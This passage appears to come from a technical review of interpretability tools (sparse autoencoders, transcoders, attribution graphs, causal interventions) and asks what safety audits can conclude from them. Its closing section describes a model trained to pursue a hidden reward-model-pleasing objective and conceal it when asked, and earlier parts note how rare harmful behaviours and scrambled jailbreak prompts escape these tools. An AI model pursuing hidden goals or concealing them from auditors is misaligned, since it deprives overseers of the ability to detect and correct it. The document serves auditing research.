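KL divergence ranks the two SAEs the other way round, with 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for the TopK SAE. These figures appear to be totals over 512-token passages, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token. KL divergence counts any change in the predictions, whether it raises or lowers the loss.

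Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the spliced model gives them 80 and 20. The KL divergence is 0.10 nats whatever the text contains, but the change in loss depends on the text. The average loss rises by 0.10 if the first token follows 60 per cent of the time, and falls by 0.09 if it follows 80 per cent of the time. When the original's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, the average change in loss equals the KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the loss can fall only where those probabilities are wrong for the text. Zeng and colleagues tested chat-tuned models on ordinary web text, which may have left room for the loss to fall.

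ScopeSAE lowered the loss by 0.44 on tokens that the original model predicted correctly and raised it by 0.14 on the others. So it mostly made the model more confident in its first choice, whether or not that choice was correct. If the original model had predicted only a quarter of the tokens correctly, the two effects would have cancelled, and the spliced model would have looked perfectly faithful when judged by average cross-entropy.

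Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the SAE leaves out. They split the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient of the prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33, so removing it does sharpen the predictions. They regard the high KL divergence as a consequence of this sharpening, not a defect. But when they trained the decoder further to match the original model's outputs, the KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 and the loss rose from below the original model's to 0.07 above it.

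Someone who wants better predictions may prefer the sharper model, but an auditor needs a description of the original model, including its uncertainty. In the two-token example, the spliced model halves the probability of the second token, which could be the one the auditor is looking for.

### Ten bits on one token in 100,000

Average scores are least informative about rare behaviour. Suppose a spliced model matches the original everywhere except on one token in 100,000, where its loss is 10 bits higher. Ten bits is a factor of 1,024, so a harmful continuation with a probability of 50 per cent in the original would have a probability of about 0.05 per cent in the spliced model. The behaviour would be practically absent, but the average loss would rise by only

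10 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0001 bits

The loss gap at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B is about 9,000 times as large. Collecting more text would not solve the problem in practice either. Shrinking the margin in Hoeffding's inequality to 0.0001 bits would take about 43 billion passages of 32 tokens, and the SAE's ordinary errors would still hide the rare one.

When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal dropped 17,400 features from the pool, the proxy's average loss changed by only about 0.0001 bits. Each feature had appeared on fewer than one token in 45,000. Most of them may well be unimportant, but if one were the only sign of a dangerous behaviour, removing it would still barely change the average.

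A guarantee about the average also allows large errors that aren't especially rare. The 1.12-bit limit on the loss gap at layer 30 would still hold if the spliced model were wrong by 10 bits per token on 11 per cent of passages and had no error on the rest.

Prompts that trigger the behaviour make the error much easier to see. If every 32-token passage contains one token with the 10-bit error, the average loss rises by 0.31 bits. To use such prompts, an auditor has to know the trigger or have a good guess. Otherwise, the auditor can look at the largest errors in a sample of ordinary text instead of the average, but the behaviour has to occur in the sample. In 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, a behaviour that affects one token in 100,000 should occur about three times, with a 4 per cent chance that it never occurs. For a behaviour that affects one token in 10 million, that chance is 97 per cent.

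## Replacing many layers at once

A spliced model tests the description of one layer. To explain how a network gets from a prompt to an answer, a description has to cover all the layers, and errors at one layer then affect the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this, developed at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

### The full replacement model

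They start from a cross-layer transcoder. Since its features can also write to later layers, the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer l is a sum over all layers up to l:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) z(1) + D(2→l) z(2) + … + D(l→l) z(l)

Here z(1) is the code at layer 1, and D(1→l) holds the directions that layer 1's features write to layer l. The replacement model replaces the MLP output at every layer l with ŷ(l).

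Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of this kind for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model has 10 million features, an average of 88 of which are active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. When it replaced all the MLPs, the top-ranked next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts.

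The test used only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excludes easy tokens, on which the two models would nearly always agree, and tokens that the original gets wrong, on which they would probably agree less often. So we can't tell from the 50 per cent figure how often they would agree on ordinary text.

The mismatches arise partly because errors compound from layer to layer. The match rate applies only to the research model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, yet its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, nearly twice that of the research model's transcoder.

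### A version that matches by construction

A model that picks a different token half the time is a poor guide to any single prompt. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They first run the original network on the prompt and record three things: the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one), the numbers by which the network divides when it rescales activations, and the transcoder's error at every layer and position,

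ε(l) = y(l) − ŷ(l)

where y(l) is the true MLP output. The local model uses the recorded attention patterns and divisors, and adds ε(l) to each reconstruction.

Once each MLP replacement's error is added back, the modified network's output must match the original's. The first layer receives the same input as in the original network, and its frozen attention block gives the same result. The MLP replacement's output ŷ plus its error (y − ŷ) equals the original MLP's output y. The second layer therefore also receives the same input as in the original network, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

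This argument does not depend on the quality of the transcoder. If every feature were always zero, ŷ would be zero, the error term would be the whole MLP output, and the match would still be exact. An exact match on the chosen prompt is therefore no evidence that the features describe the network. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point, and compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

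The local model freezes attention and rescaling to make the computation easy to divide up. The input to each feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*. Each node is a token, an active feature, an error term or a candidate output, and each edge is the amount one node adds to another.

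The research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed features that promote "DAG". The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, with a 20 per cent reduction in the share of the behaviour that the graph explains.

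### Replacement and completeness scores

Since the outputs always match, a local model needs a different measure of quality. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph's influence comes from error terms, using two scores whose formulas Zhuo and colleagues set out in full. Both begin by dropping the signs of the edges and dividing each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they become shares. Here is a small graph with one token, two features and an error term feeding each step:

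| Node | Incoming edges | As shares |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | token +4, error −1 | token 0.8, error 0.2 |
| Feature B | A +3, error +1 | A 0.75, error 0.25 |
| Answer | B +3, A +1, error −1 | B 0.6, A 0.2, error 0.2 |

The *replacement score* is the share of the answer that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error term. B supplies 0.6 of the answer. A supplies 0.2 directly and another 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 through B, for a total of 0.65. The token supplies 0.8 of A, so the score is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. The other 0.48 comes from error terms.

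The *completeness score* asks, for each node separately, what share of its input comes from something other than an error term. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the answer and the answer itself by 1:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.8) ÷ (1 + 0.6 + 0.65) = 0.79

The replacement score is lower because losses compound along a path. If every node took a share c of its input from non-error nodes, a path of k steps would keep a share of cᵏ. This rough formula fits one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, in which the model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, which is about 0.80 to the power of 2.2. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37, which is about 0.78 to the power of 4.

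So the two methods explained almost the same share of each step, and the large gap in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the other method. Shorter paths are a real advantage if the steps they leave out only repeat the same feature from layer to layer. But a cross-layer transcoder can also shorten a path by skipping a step that the network takes, and this raises the replacement score just as much.

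Neither score can detect this, because both are calculated inside the local model, where a wrong feature raises them as much as a right one. The cross-layer transcoder for the hand-built XOR network represented a two-step computation as one step, but it reconstructed both layers perfectly. Because that left no error terms, it would score 1 on both measures by these definitions.

### Results from 2026

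| Source | Network | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | 18-layer research model | 88 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | not stated | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 100 prompts | Qwen3-8B-Base | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The middle row comes from *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. The table doesn't show that these transcoders are the best of the three, partly because GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B are much smaller than Qwen3-8B-Base. Draye and colleagues also round their evaluation figures and don't describe their prompts, and the choice of prompts matters. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the next token was rare in general text, had not appeared earlier in the prompt, and received a probability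 below about 82 per cent from the original model. Paths for such tokens may well be longer, or rely more on error terms, than paths for tokens that are easier to predict.

The number of active features also affects the replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs on the same network and prompts, so their results isolate this effect better than the table does. A JumpReLU transcoder left 32.2 per cent of the variance unexplained, the most of the four, but had the second-highest replacement score, 0.589. A design that gave every layer an equal number of features left 27.6 per cent unexplained but scored lower, at 0.577. The JumpReLU transcoder had 452 active features and the other design had 360. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the extra features, which gave influence more paths that avoid the error terms.

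Draye and colleagues tried training a transcoder to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. They therefore still train on reconstruction error as a stand-in, although the JumpReLU result shows that the two measures don't always rank transcoders in the same order.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps. Its early layers process the text and the image separately and connect them only through attention. As with language models, the substitutions leave the output unchanged on the chosen input. When the target was an image feature, features in the pruned graph accounted for 46 per cent of the target's input, error terms for 30 per cent, and the original text and noise for 12 per cent. Pruning and thresholds had removed the rest. For targets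 in the text, features accounted for 84 per cent.

These percentages differ from replacement scores because they divide up the input to one feature inside the network, not the final output, and because their error terms include parts of the graph that the researchers didn't have the computing power to explore. The transcoders in these case studies also cover only 16 of the generator's 57 blocks. Still, the gap between 46 and 84 per cent shows that the quality of a description can vary a lot within one network.

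*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports by far the highest figure, 98.7 per cent top-token agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model. This corresponds to 148 of 150 prompts, with 50 for each of three tasks. The prompts came from software that stores facts about a user, and all followed fixed templates. In one task, the model had to choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Agreement should be much easier to achieve on prompts like these than on the uncertain tokens that Ameisen and colleagues selected.

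The paper also doesn't specify whether the replacement model in this test included error terms. If it did, agreement was guaranteed apart from rounding errors. The average KL divergence was 0.0004, which would be remarkably low for a network with all 28 of its MLP blocks replaced. Until this is clear, the 98.7 per cent shouldn't count as evidence that transcoders can replace a whole network.

### Do the features have to be learned?

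Using every neuron in the original network as a feature trivially gives a replacement score of 1, because it leaves no error, but the graph is then as complicated as the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines a compromise that keeps only the most active neurons on each token, usually about 50 per layer. In current models a neuron's value can be positive or negative, so the study counts each neuron as two possible features, one for each sign.

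In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the MLP with the selected neurons alone left more variance unexplained than a constant guess would, and it changed the model's predictions a lot. The researchers then trained a single matrix to adjust the neurons' combined output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence from the original model than the transcoders did, but their reconstruction error remained much higher. The pattern was the same in other models. Further additions to the neuron-based version reduced its reconstruction error but did not improve its KL divergence.

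A transcoder can therefore reproduce more of an MLP's output than the selected neurons do and still preserve the network's predictions less accurately, presumably because part of what it reproduces has little effect on them. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from training, since the researchers trained the correction matrix partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output. But the matrix has far fewer parameters than a transcoder, so the selected neurons must already contain most of what the predictions depend on.

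Replacement scores give yet another ranking. With 10 to 100 active features, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. An auditor's choice between neurons and transcoders would therefore depend on the measure used.

The study's other main finding is that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. A feature counts as a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary, and the share rises with model size. Because they are active far more often than other features, they account for 58 to 83 per cent of active features. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40 per cent of late-layer nodes for all but one of the transcoders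 tested. They are much less common in early layers.

Neuron features also recur more reliably when training starts from different random values. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both. With 32,000 features per dictionary, about 9,800 were shared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, the number shared rose only to 22,000, hardly more than the 20,480 that the layer's own neurons provide when each sign counts separately. (Fewer than half of these 22,000 met the definition of a neuron feature, so copying neurons doesn't explain all the stable features in very wide dictionaries.)

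The starting values can determine which features a transcoder learns. When the researchers began training with encoder directions taken from neurons, 92 per cent of the finished features resembled a neuron, by a looser standard, compared with 11 per cent after a random start. Training reached the same loss from both starts, but faster from the neuron directions. The loss evidently doesn't determine a unique list of features, so an auditor could have been given a very different list that fits just as well.

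Transcoders are still useful because their features are easier to interpret than neurons. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 76 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder combines neurons into features that respond only to "red". The researchers are unsure whether the network itself uses these features as units, whereas neurons are certainly part of the network, even when nobody can say what they represent.

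### What the error terms carry

An error term is what the earlier discussion of reduced models called a correction from outside. The true error at a layer depends on the full activation, including the part that the code leaves out. To run by itself, a reduced model would have to compute this error from its own codes, which is the closure problem again. The local replacement model instead takes the error from a recording of the original network, which hides the problem on one prompt without solving it.

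A correction recorded on one input can make the answer worse on another, as the earlier example with two numbers shows. The reduced model kept a and ignored b, and after two steps it gave 0.25 instead of the true 0.45. Recording the missing 0.2 and adding it back makes the answer exact. If a starts at −1 instead of 1, the true value is −0.45 and the reduced model gives −0.25. Adding the recorded 0.2 gives −0.05, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected answer. The right correction depends on b, and the recording contains b's effect for only one starting point.

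An error term can be large without any information being missing. If a transcoder left out the same vector on every prompt, one could add that vector to the model as a constant, and the codes would still predict the next step well. An error term matters for closure when it varies between prompts with similar codes and later layers respond to the difference. The subject–verb experiments in Gemma 2 2B found errors of this kind in SAEs. Nobody seems to have reported how common they are in attribution graphs.

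Within a graph, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A reader can see that an error affected a feature, but not what the error represents or which part of the prompt it came from. This problem is worst on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this. This is a problem for auditors because people trying to get past a model's safeguards write prompts like this one.

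### What frozen attention leaves out

The attention patterns are also recorded from the original network, where they change with the activations. The local model keeps them fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

Sometimes the computation we want to explain is how the network chooses where to attend. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". Language models predict "Sally" because certain attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) find the earlier "Aunt" and copy what came after it. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graph for such a prompt simply connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". If the text also mentioned "Uncle Bob" and we changed the last word to "Uncle", the original network should switch to "Bob". The local model would still copy from the position of "Sally",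 because it reuses the attention pattern recorded on the original prompt.

The graph for a multiple-choice question had the same problem. When asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", which doesn't explain why the model chose B over the other options. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct answers and that affected the model's choice. The graph had missed their role because they acted through attention.

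Something may therefore be important even if its connection in a graph is weak. In the graph for the "DAG" example, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

Freezing the rescaling has a similar drawback. Sun and colleagues studied a pair of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that affected the model's confidence mostly by lengthening the activation, which made the final rescaling shrink everything else. If the divisor is fixed, such a feature would have only a very weak edge to the output, even though it changes every probability. An auditor could therefore overlook a mechanism that makes the model more or less certain of an answer.

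So a graph can have few error terms and still omit the decisive step, because neither score counts frozen attention as unexplained. Perturbing the original network could reveal such a step, but only if the attention patterns can change in response. Ameisen and colleagues also kept the patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments.

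## Whether interventions on features have the predicted effects

The local model behind an attribution graph reproduces the original output however poor its features are, because error terms make up the difference. To find out whether the graph's edges are right, researchers have to change something inside the network. Even without error terms, matching outputs wouldn't show that the edges are right. Suppose two networks each add three numbers a, b and c. Network 1 computes u = a + b and then u + c. Network 2 computes w = b + c and then a + w. Their outputs agree on every input, so comparing outputs can't show which one adds a and b first.

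Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a form of mechanistic faithfulness that requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's at each layer over a chosen range of inputs. This criterion distinguishes the two networks, but it only compares recorded values. If c equals a + b throughout the data, then u always equals c, and the recorded values are consistent with a last step of u + c, 2u or 2c. Setting u to 30 while keeping c at 3 distinguishes them, because the outputs are then 33, 60 and 6, respectively.

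### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this idea into a general condition. They start with a detailed model L, such as a neural network, and a simpler model H, such as an algorithm. A map τ sends each full state of L to a state of H, and a map ω sends each intervention on L to an intervention on H. The simpler model is an exact description if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

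τ(state of L after I) = state of H after ω(I)

Changing the network and then summarising the result must therefore agree with summarising the change and making it in the simple model.

In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run the network on one input, the base, but set one internal quantity to the value it takes on another input, the source. Suppose we hypothesize that a network computes S = a + b and then S + c. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (10, 20, 30), S becomes 30 and the predicted answer is 30 + 3 = 33. Swapping u in network 1 gives 33. Network 2 contains no quantity equal to a + b. Swapping w there gives 1 + 50 = 51, and swapping a gives 10 + 5 = 15.

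One swap isn't enough, though. With the source (4, 5, 6), the hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12, and swapping w in network 2 gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. Researchers therefore test many base-source pairs and report the share on which the two models agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and this score reduces to ordinary output accuracy.

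It follows from the definitions that lumpability is also a special case. If the only interventions set the input of a single layer, the equation above becomes the earlier condition ψ∘f = g∘φ. Causal abstraction can be a stricter condition than lumpability on ordinary text, because a swap may combine an S from one sentence with a c from another even if the two never occur together.

Exact agreement is too much to expect of a language model, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. Anyone using it has to choose how to measure disagreement, which interventions to sample, and whether to report the average or another statistic. The choice of statistic can matter a lot. One of their examples amounts to adding the last digits of two numbers and forgetting to carry. The answer is wrong by 10 for 45 of the 100 possible pairs and right for the rest, so the average error is 4.5 even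 though the error on each pair is either 0 or 10.

SAEs fit this framework only approximately, because they always leave some of the network's activations unreconstructed. The theory doesn't cover how this reconstruction error behaves when someone edits the features.

### Two tests of a reduction

The definition of a reduced model implies two tests of whether a list of features can serve as one. In a *feature-change test*, researchers change one feature, use the reduced model to predict the effect, and check the prediction against the original network. In a *fixed-code test*, they change the activation without changing its code, and check that no later code or output changes.

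A description can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a later quantity is y = 2z + r, where z is a feature and r is something the code omits. A description in which y rises by 2 whenever z rises by 1 passes every feature-change test, but it fails the fixed-code test because y also changes with r. Now suppose y = 2z and the description wrongly gives the factor as 3. This description passes the fixed-code test, because y depends only on z, but fails the feature-change test. If the fixed-code test passed for every activation, some reduced model would follow the network exactly. The feature-change test checks whether the proposed model does.

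Most published experiments resemble the feature-change test. The fixed-code test is harder to run because the activation can move in at least d − k directions, usually thousands, without changing its code, and trying random movements is unlikely to reveal the few that matter. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, can avoid this problem. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the method replaces each internal value with one from a different, randomly chosen input on which the hypothesised variable is the same. If the hypothesis is that only the sum S = a + b matters, the value computed from a = 1 and b = 4 may replace the value computed from a = 2 and b = 3. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

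A fixed-code test is hard to apply directly to SAEs because two prompts rarely have identical codes. The subject–verb experiments on Gemma 2 2B came close to one. Exchanging the SAE errors of singular and plural sentences shifted the model's choice of verb, although the altered activation may not get exactly the same code. Behaviour suppressed by editing features could also return through the SAE error.

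A fixed-code test also needs many contexts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define the behavioural null-space as the set of changes that don't change the output for any activation in a given collection. They observe that researchers might deliberately perturb this space to check that it is null. But they built a small network in which an edit seems harmless in one context and not in another. The network outputs class A, B or C. Without the edit, a context value of 0.9 isn't enough to produce C. With the edit, the network outputs A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is 0.9. Someone who tested only low values would conclude that the context didn't matter.

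### Perturbation checks of traced circuits

Changing a feature's activation tests the predictions of an attribution graph. Suppose feature i has an activation of 3, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the activation of feature j, which is 2. Switching i off should lower j to 0.5, and doubling i should raise j to 3.5. Ameisen and colleagues perturb features in the original network in this way and compare the effects with their graphs' predictions.

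The original network can behave differently from the prediction even if the edge is correct. The edit also affects MLP blocks between the two features, and the graph includes these effects only to the extent that it contains the relevant features. Attention patterns can't change, because Ameisen and colleagues kept them fixed, so their checks don't test what determines where the network attends.

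The choice of which features to test also limits the conclusion. Testing the strong edges in a graph can show that some are wrong, but not that an edge is missing. In the hand-built XOR network, the cross-layer transcoder's account had no edge from the intermediate neuron e to the answer. An experimenter would have found this mistake only by changing e despite the missing edge.

The size of the edit matters too. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, also from 2025, multiply feature values by up to 15. In the example above, that would raise j from 2 to 23. If a later neuron responds only when j exceeds 10, and j never gets that high on ordinary text, the neuron will contribute only to the edited output. A large edit can therefore show that a feature can influence an answer, but researchers have to change the feature by a usual amount to show that it does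 so at its usual strength.

### Correct representations and uncorrected errors

Auditors might also hope to use edits to correct mistakes, for example by strengthening the right features when a network represents a danger internally but fails to act on it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this with 400 medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards and missed 79. Yet a probe, a simple linear classifier that read the model's activations, had a 98.2 per cent chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one.

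The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the 20 most relevant features to their average activation in correctly flagged cases. This corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 correct answers. Doubling the strength made no difference, and intervening on random features also had no effect.

The most successful method the researchers tried moved the activation along a single direction, the average difference in activation between flagged and missed hazards. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 misses (24 per cent) and made 4 correct answers wrong. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and made 5 wrong, no better than a random direction. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at the highest strength.

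Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has knowledge it doesn't act on. They put the gap between knowledge and action at 53 percentage points, but they got this figure by subtracting the share of hazards the model flagged from a ranking score, which is a different kind of quantity. The gap may also be narrower than it looks, partly because the study used a keyword search to decide whether the model had flagged a hazard. A refined version of the search raised the share flagged from 45 to 73 per cent, which would cut the misses from 79 to 39.

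The mix of cases may also have helped the probe. A physician wrote half of the cases and the rest were real patient messages. The written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a probe that recognised only which half a case came from would already score about 83 per cent. (This figure is calculated from the numbers of cases. The study doesn't report how much of the probe's score came from this difference.)

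The failure of the SAE features is also hard to interpret. The SAE was trained on only about 63,000 activations, all from the same 400 cases, and 1,455 of its features were active on an average token, so its codes were hardly sparse. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, which is possible, but they didn't measure it. The absence of any effect is odd, because replacing an activation with a reconstruction usually changes at least some of a model's text. The edit may have been far too weak, or it may have been applied incorrectly.

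Even so, the study shows how easy it is to mistake correlation for causation. The researchers chose features because they accompanied hazards, but that correlation isn't enough to predict what happens when the features change. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about probes, which can find information that the network never uses. A feature list can accurately describe what an activation contains without giving an auditor any way to change the answer.

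### Feature edits compared with dense steering

A successful edit is evidence for the features only if it has been fairly compared with other kinds of edit. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares switching off SAE features with dense steering, which shifts the whole activation along one direction. Both change how often a chat model refuses harmful requests. If the network controls refusal through these features, editing them should change the refusal rate more than dense steering does for the same amount of disturbance.

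When Luo and colleagues applied feature edits and dense steering to the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, the feature edits changed the outcome on 3 to 29 per cent fewer prompts. Dense steering also did at least as well as the feature edits when they restricted it to directions that the chosen features could express. Feature edits had seemed more effective in a comparison that held the total disturbance roughly equal, where they changed the outcome on 7 to 10 per cent more of the prompts. But in that comparison the dense steering was spread over every layer, while the feature edits all fell on one.

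In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the feature edits had a large advantage over steering spread across all layers, but the study didn't compare them with other kinds of steering in these models. Against those, the advantage might shrink or reverse here too.

Luo and colleagues also found side effects that one wouldn't expect from a list of features. Switching off a large random set of features in Gemma 2 9B hardly changed its refusals but lowered its score on a school mathematics test from 70 to 38 per cent. In the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, after the largest feature edit in the comparison, one automated judge counted a changed outcome on 48 per cent of prompts and a second judge on fewer than 1 per cent. Much of the apparent success there seems to have been text that looked unsafe without fulfilling the request.

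No single feature controlled refusal on its own. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the most relevant feature changed the outcome on at most 4 per cent of prompts. The features may still be the right units, since a network may well spread refusal over many of them. But dense steering gets similar results without using features, so success at changing refusals is weak evidence for any particular list of features. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that being able to control a network doesn't imply understanding its mechanism, although understanding a mechanism through interchange interventions does imply being able to control the network.

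### Edits outside the network's normal range

In all of these experiments, the edited activation may be one the network never normally produces, so the network's response may not reflect its normal behaviour. Grant and colleagues prove that combining real activations can produce such states. For example, if the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also find measurable shifts in real models for several common methods, including SAE reconstruction, which changes activations even when nobody edits a feature.

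Leaving the normal range can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues describe a network that reports class A if any of three hidden neurons is active. Normal A inputs activate the first or the second. The third computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is zero on all normal inputs. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B input (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates the first neuron, as a real A might. But (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third. Both edits succeed, and someone who looked only at the answers would think that both had used the network's usual method.

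Some edits avoid the problem because they create a state that an ordinary input also produces. In the three-number sum, setting u to 30 while c stays at 3 creates the same state as the input (10, 20, 3). Such an input won't always exist for a language model, and edits that separate quantities that always occur together are often the most informative. Another reply is that unusual states are harmless if the unusual part has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues accept this but stress that it depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter the intermediate steps. They also trained interventions to stay closer to normal activations without losing accuracy, but concede that this doesn't guarantee the network is using its usual mechanism.

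Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how much closeness helps. They planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions could activate them. They then switched the pathways off to identify exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

Distance from normal activations was a poor warning sign that an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", these successes were on average closer to normal activations than the genuine ones, by two common measures of distance. One likely reason is that a small, ordinary-looking change can change the choice through a planted pathway, while the genuine route often needs a larger one.

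Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to its range on normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check identified false successes well when a planted pathway pushed single neurons outside their ranges, but was much less reliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

Interventions optimised by training were the most likely to mislead. In one common method, training searches for a direction along which swapping activations gives the desired answer. On the "he" or "she" task, when the planted pathways visibly affected single neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of this method's successes relied mostly on those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced the share to under 5 per cent, but Liu and Chen haven't tried this on the larger models.

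Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of standard interventions' successes relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is good news for methods such as swapping whole activations, though the study didn't include edits to SAE features. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions. About 30 per cent of its successes on a subject–verb task looked suspicious, but Liu and Chen had no planted pathway to switch off, so they can't confirm that these successes were false.

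The low figure also depends on what the check can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of false successes when single neurons went outside their ranges, but at most 2.6 per cent when only their combination was unusual.

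## What safety audits can conclude from these tools

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. Marks and colleagues gave the model made-up research about biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to act on some of these biases. The model also began to act on biases it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Training penalised any mention of the biases, and the model did not reveal its aim when asked.

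Marks later wrote in an online exchange that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good alternative to SAEs, which had at first looked like the best tool for this audit. The result therefore shows that auditors can uncover a hidden objective, but not that they need an SAE. SAEs may matter more to outside auditors, who often can't see the training data.

### Tracing the hidden objective

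Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the same model with attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features and found a feature that represents biases in reward models. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about the invented research. It was also active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the topic, but in only 1 when they removed the chat formatting.

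They then suppressed this feature and several related ones in the original model. Before suppression, the model followed a list of law schools with advice to call the emergency services in 42 per cent of 50 samples and a reminder to vote in 56 per cent. Suppression reduced these rates to 6 per cent and zero. It also cut the probability of an unrequested extra verse after a poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model's habit of recommending chocolate relied mostly on other pathways, but suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

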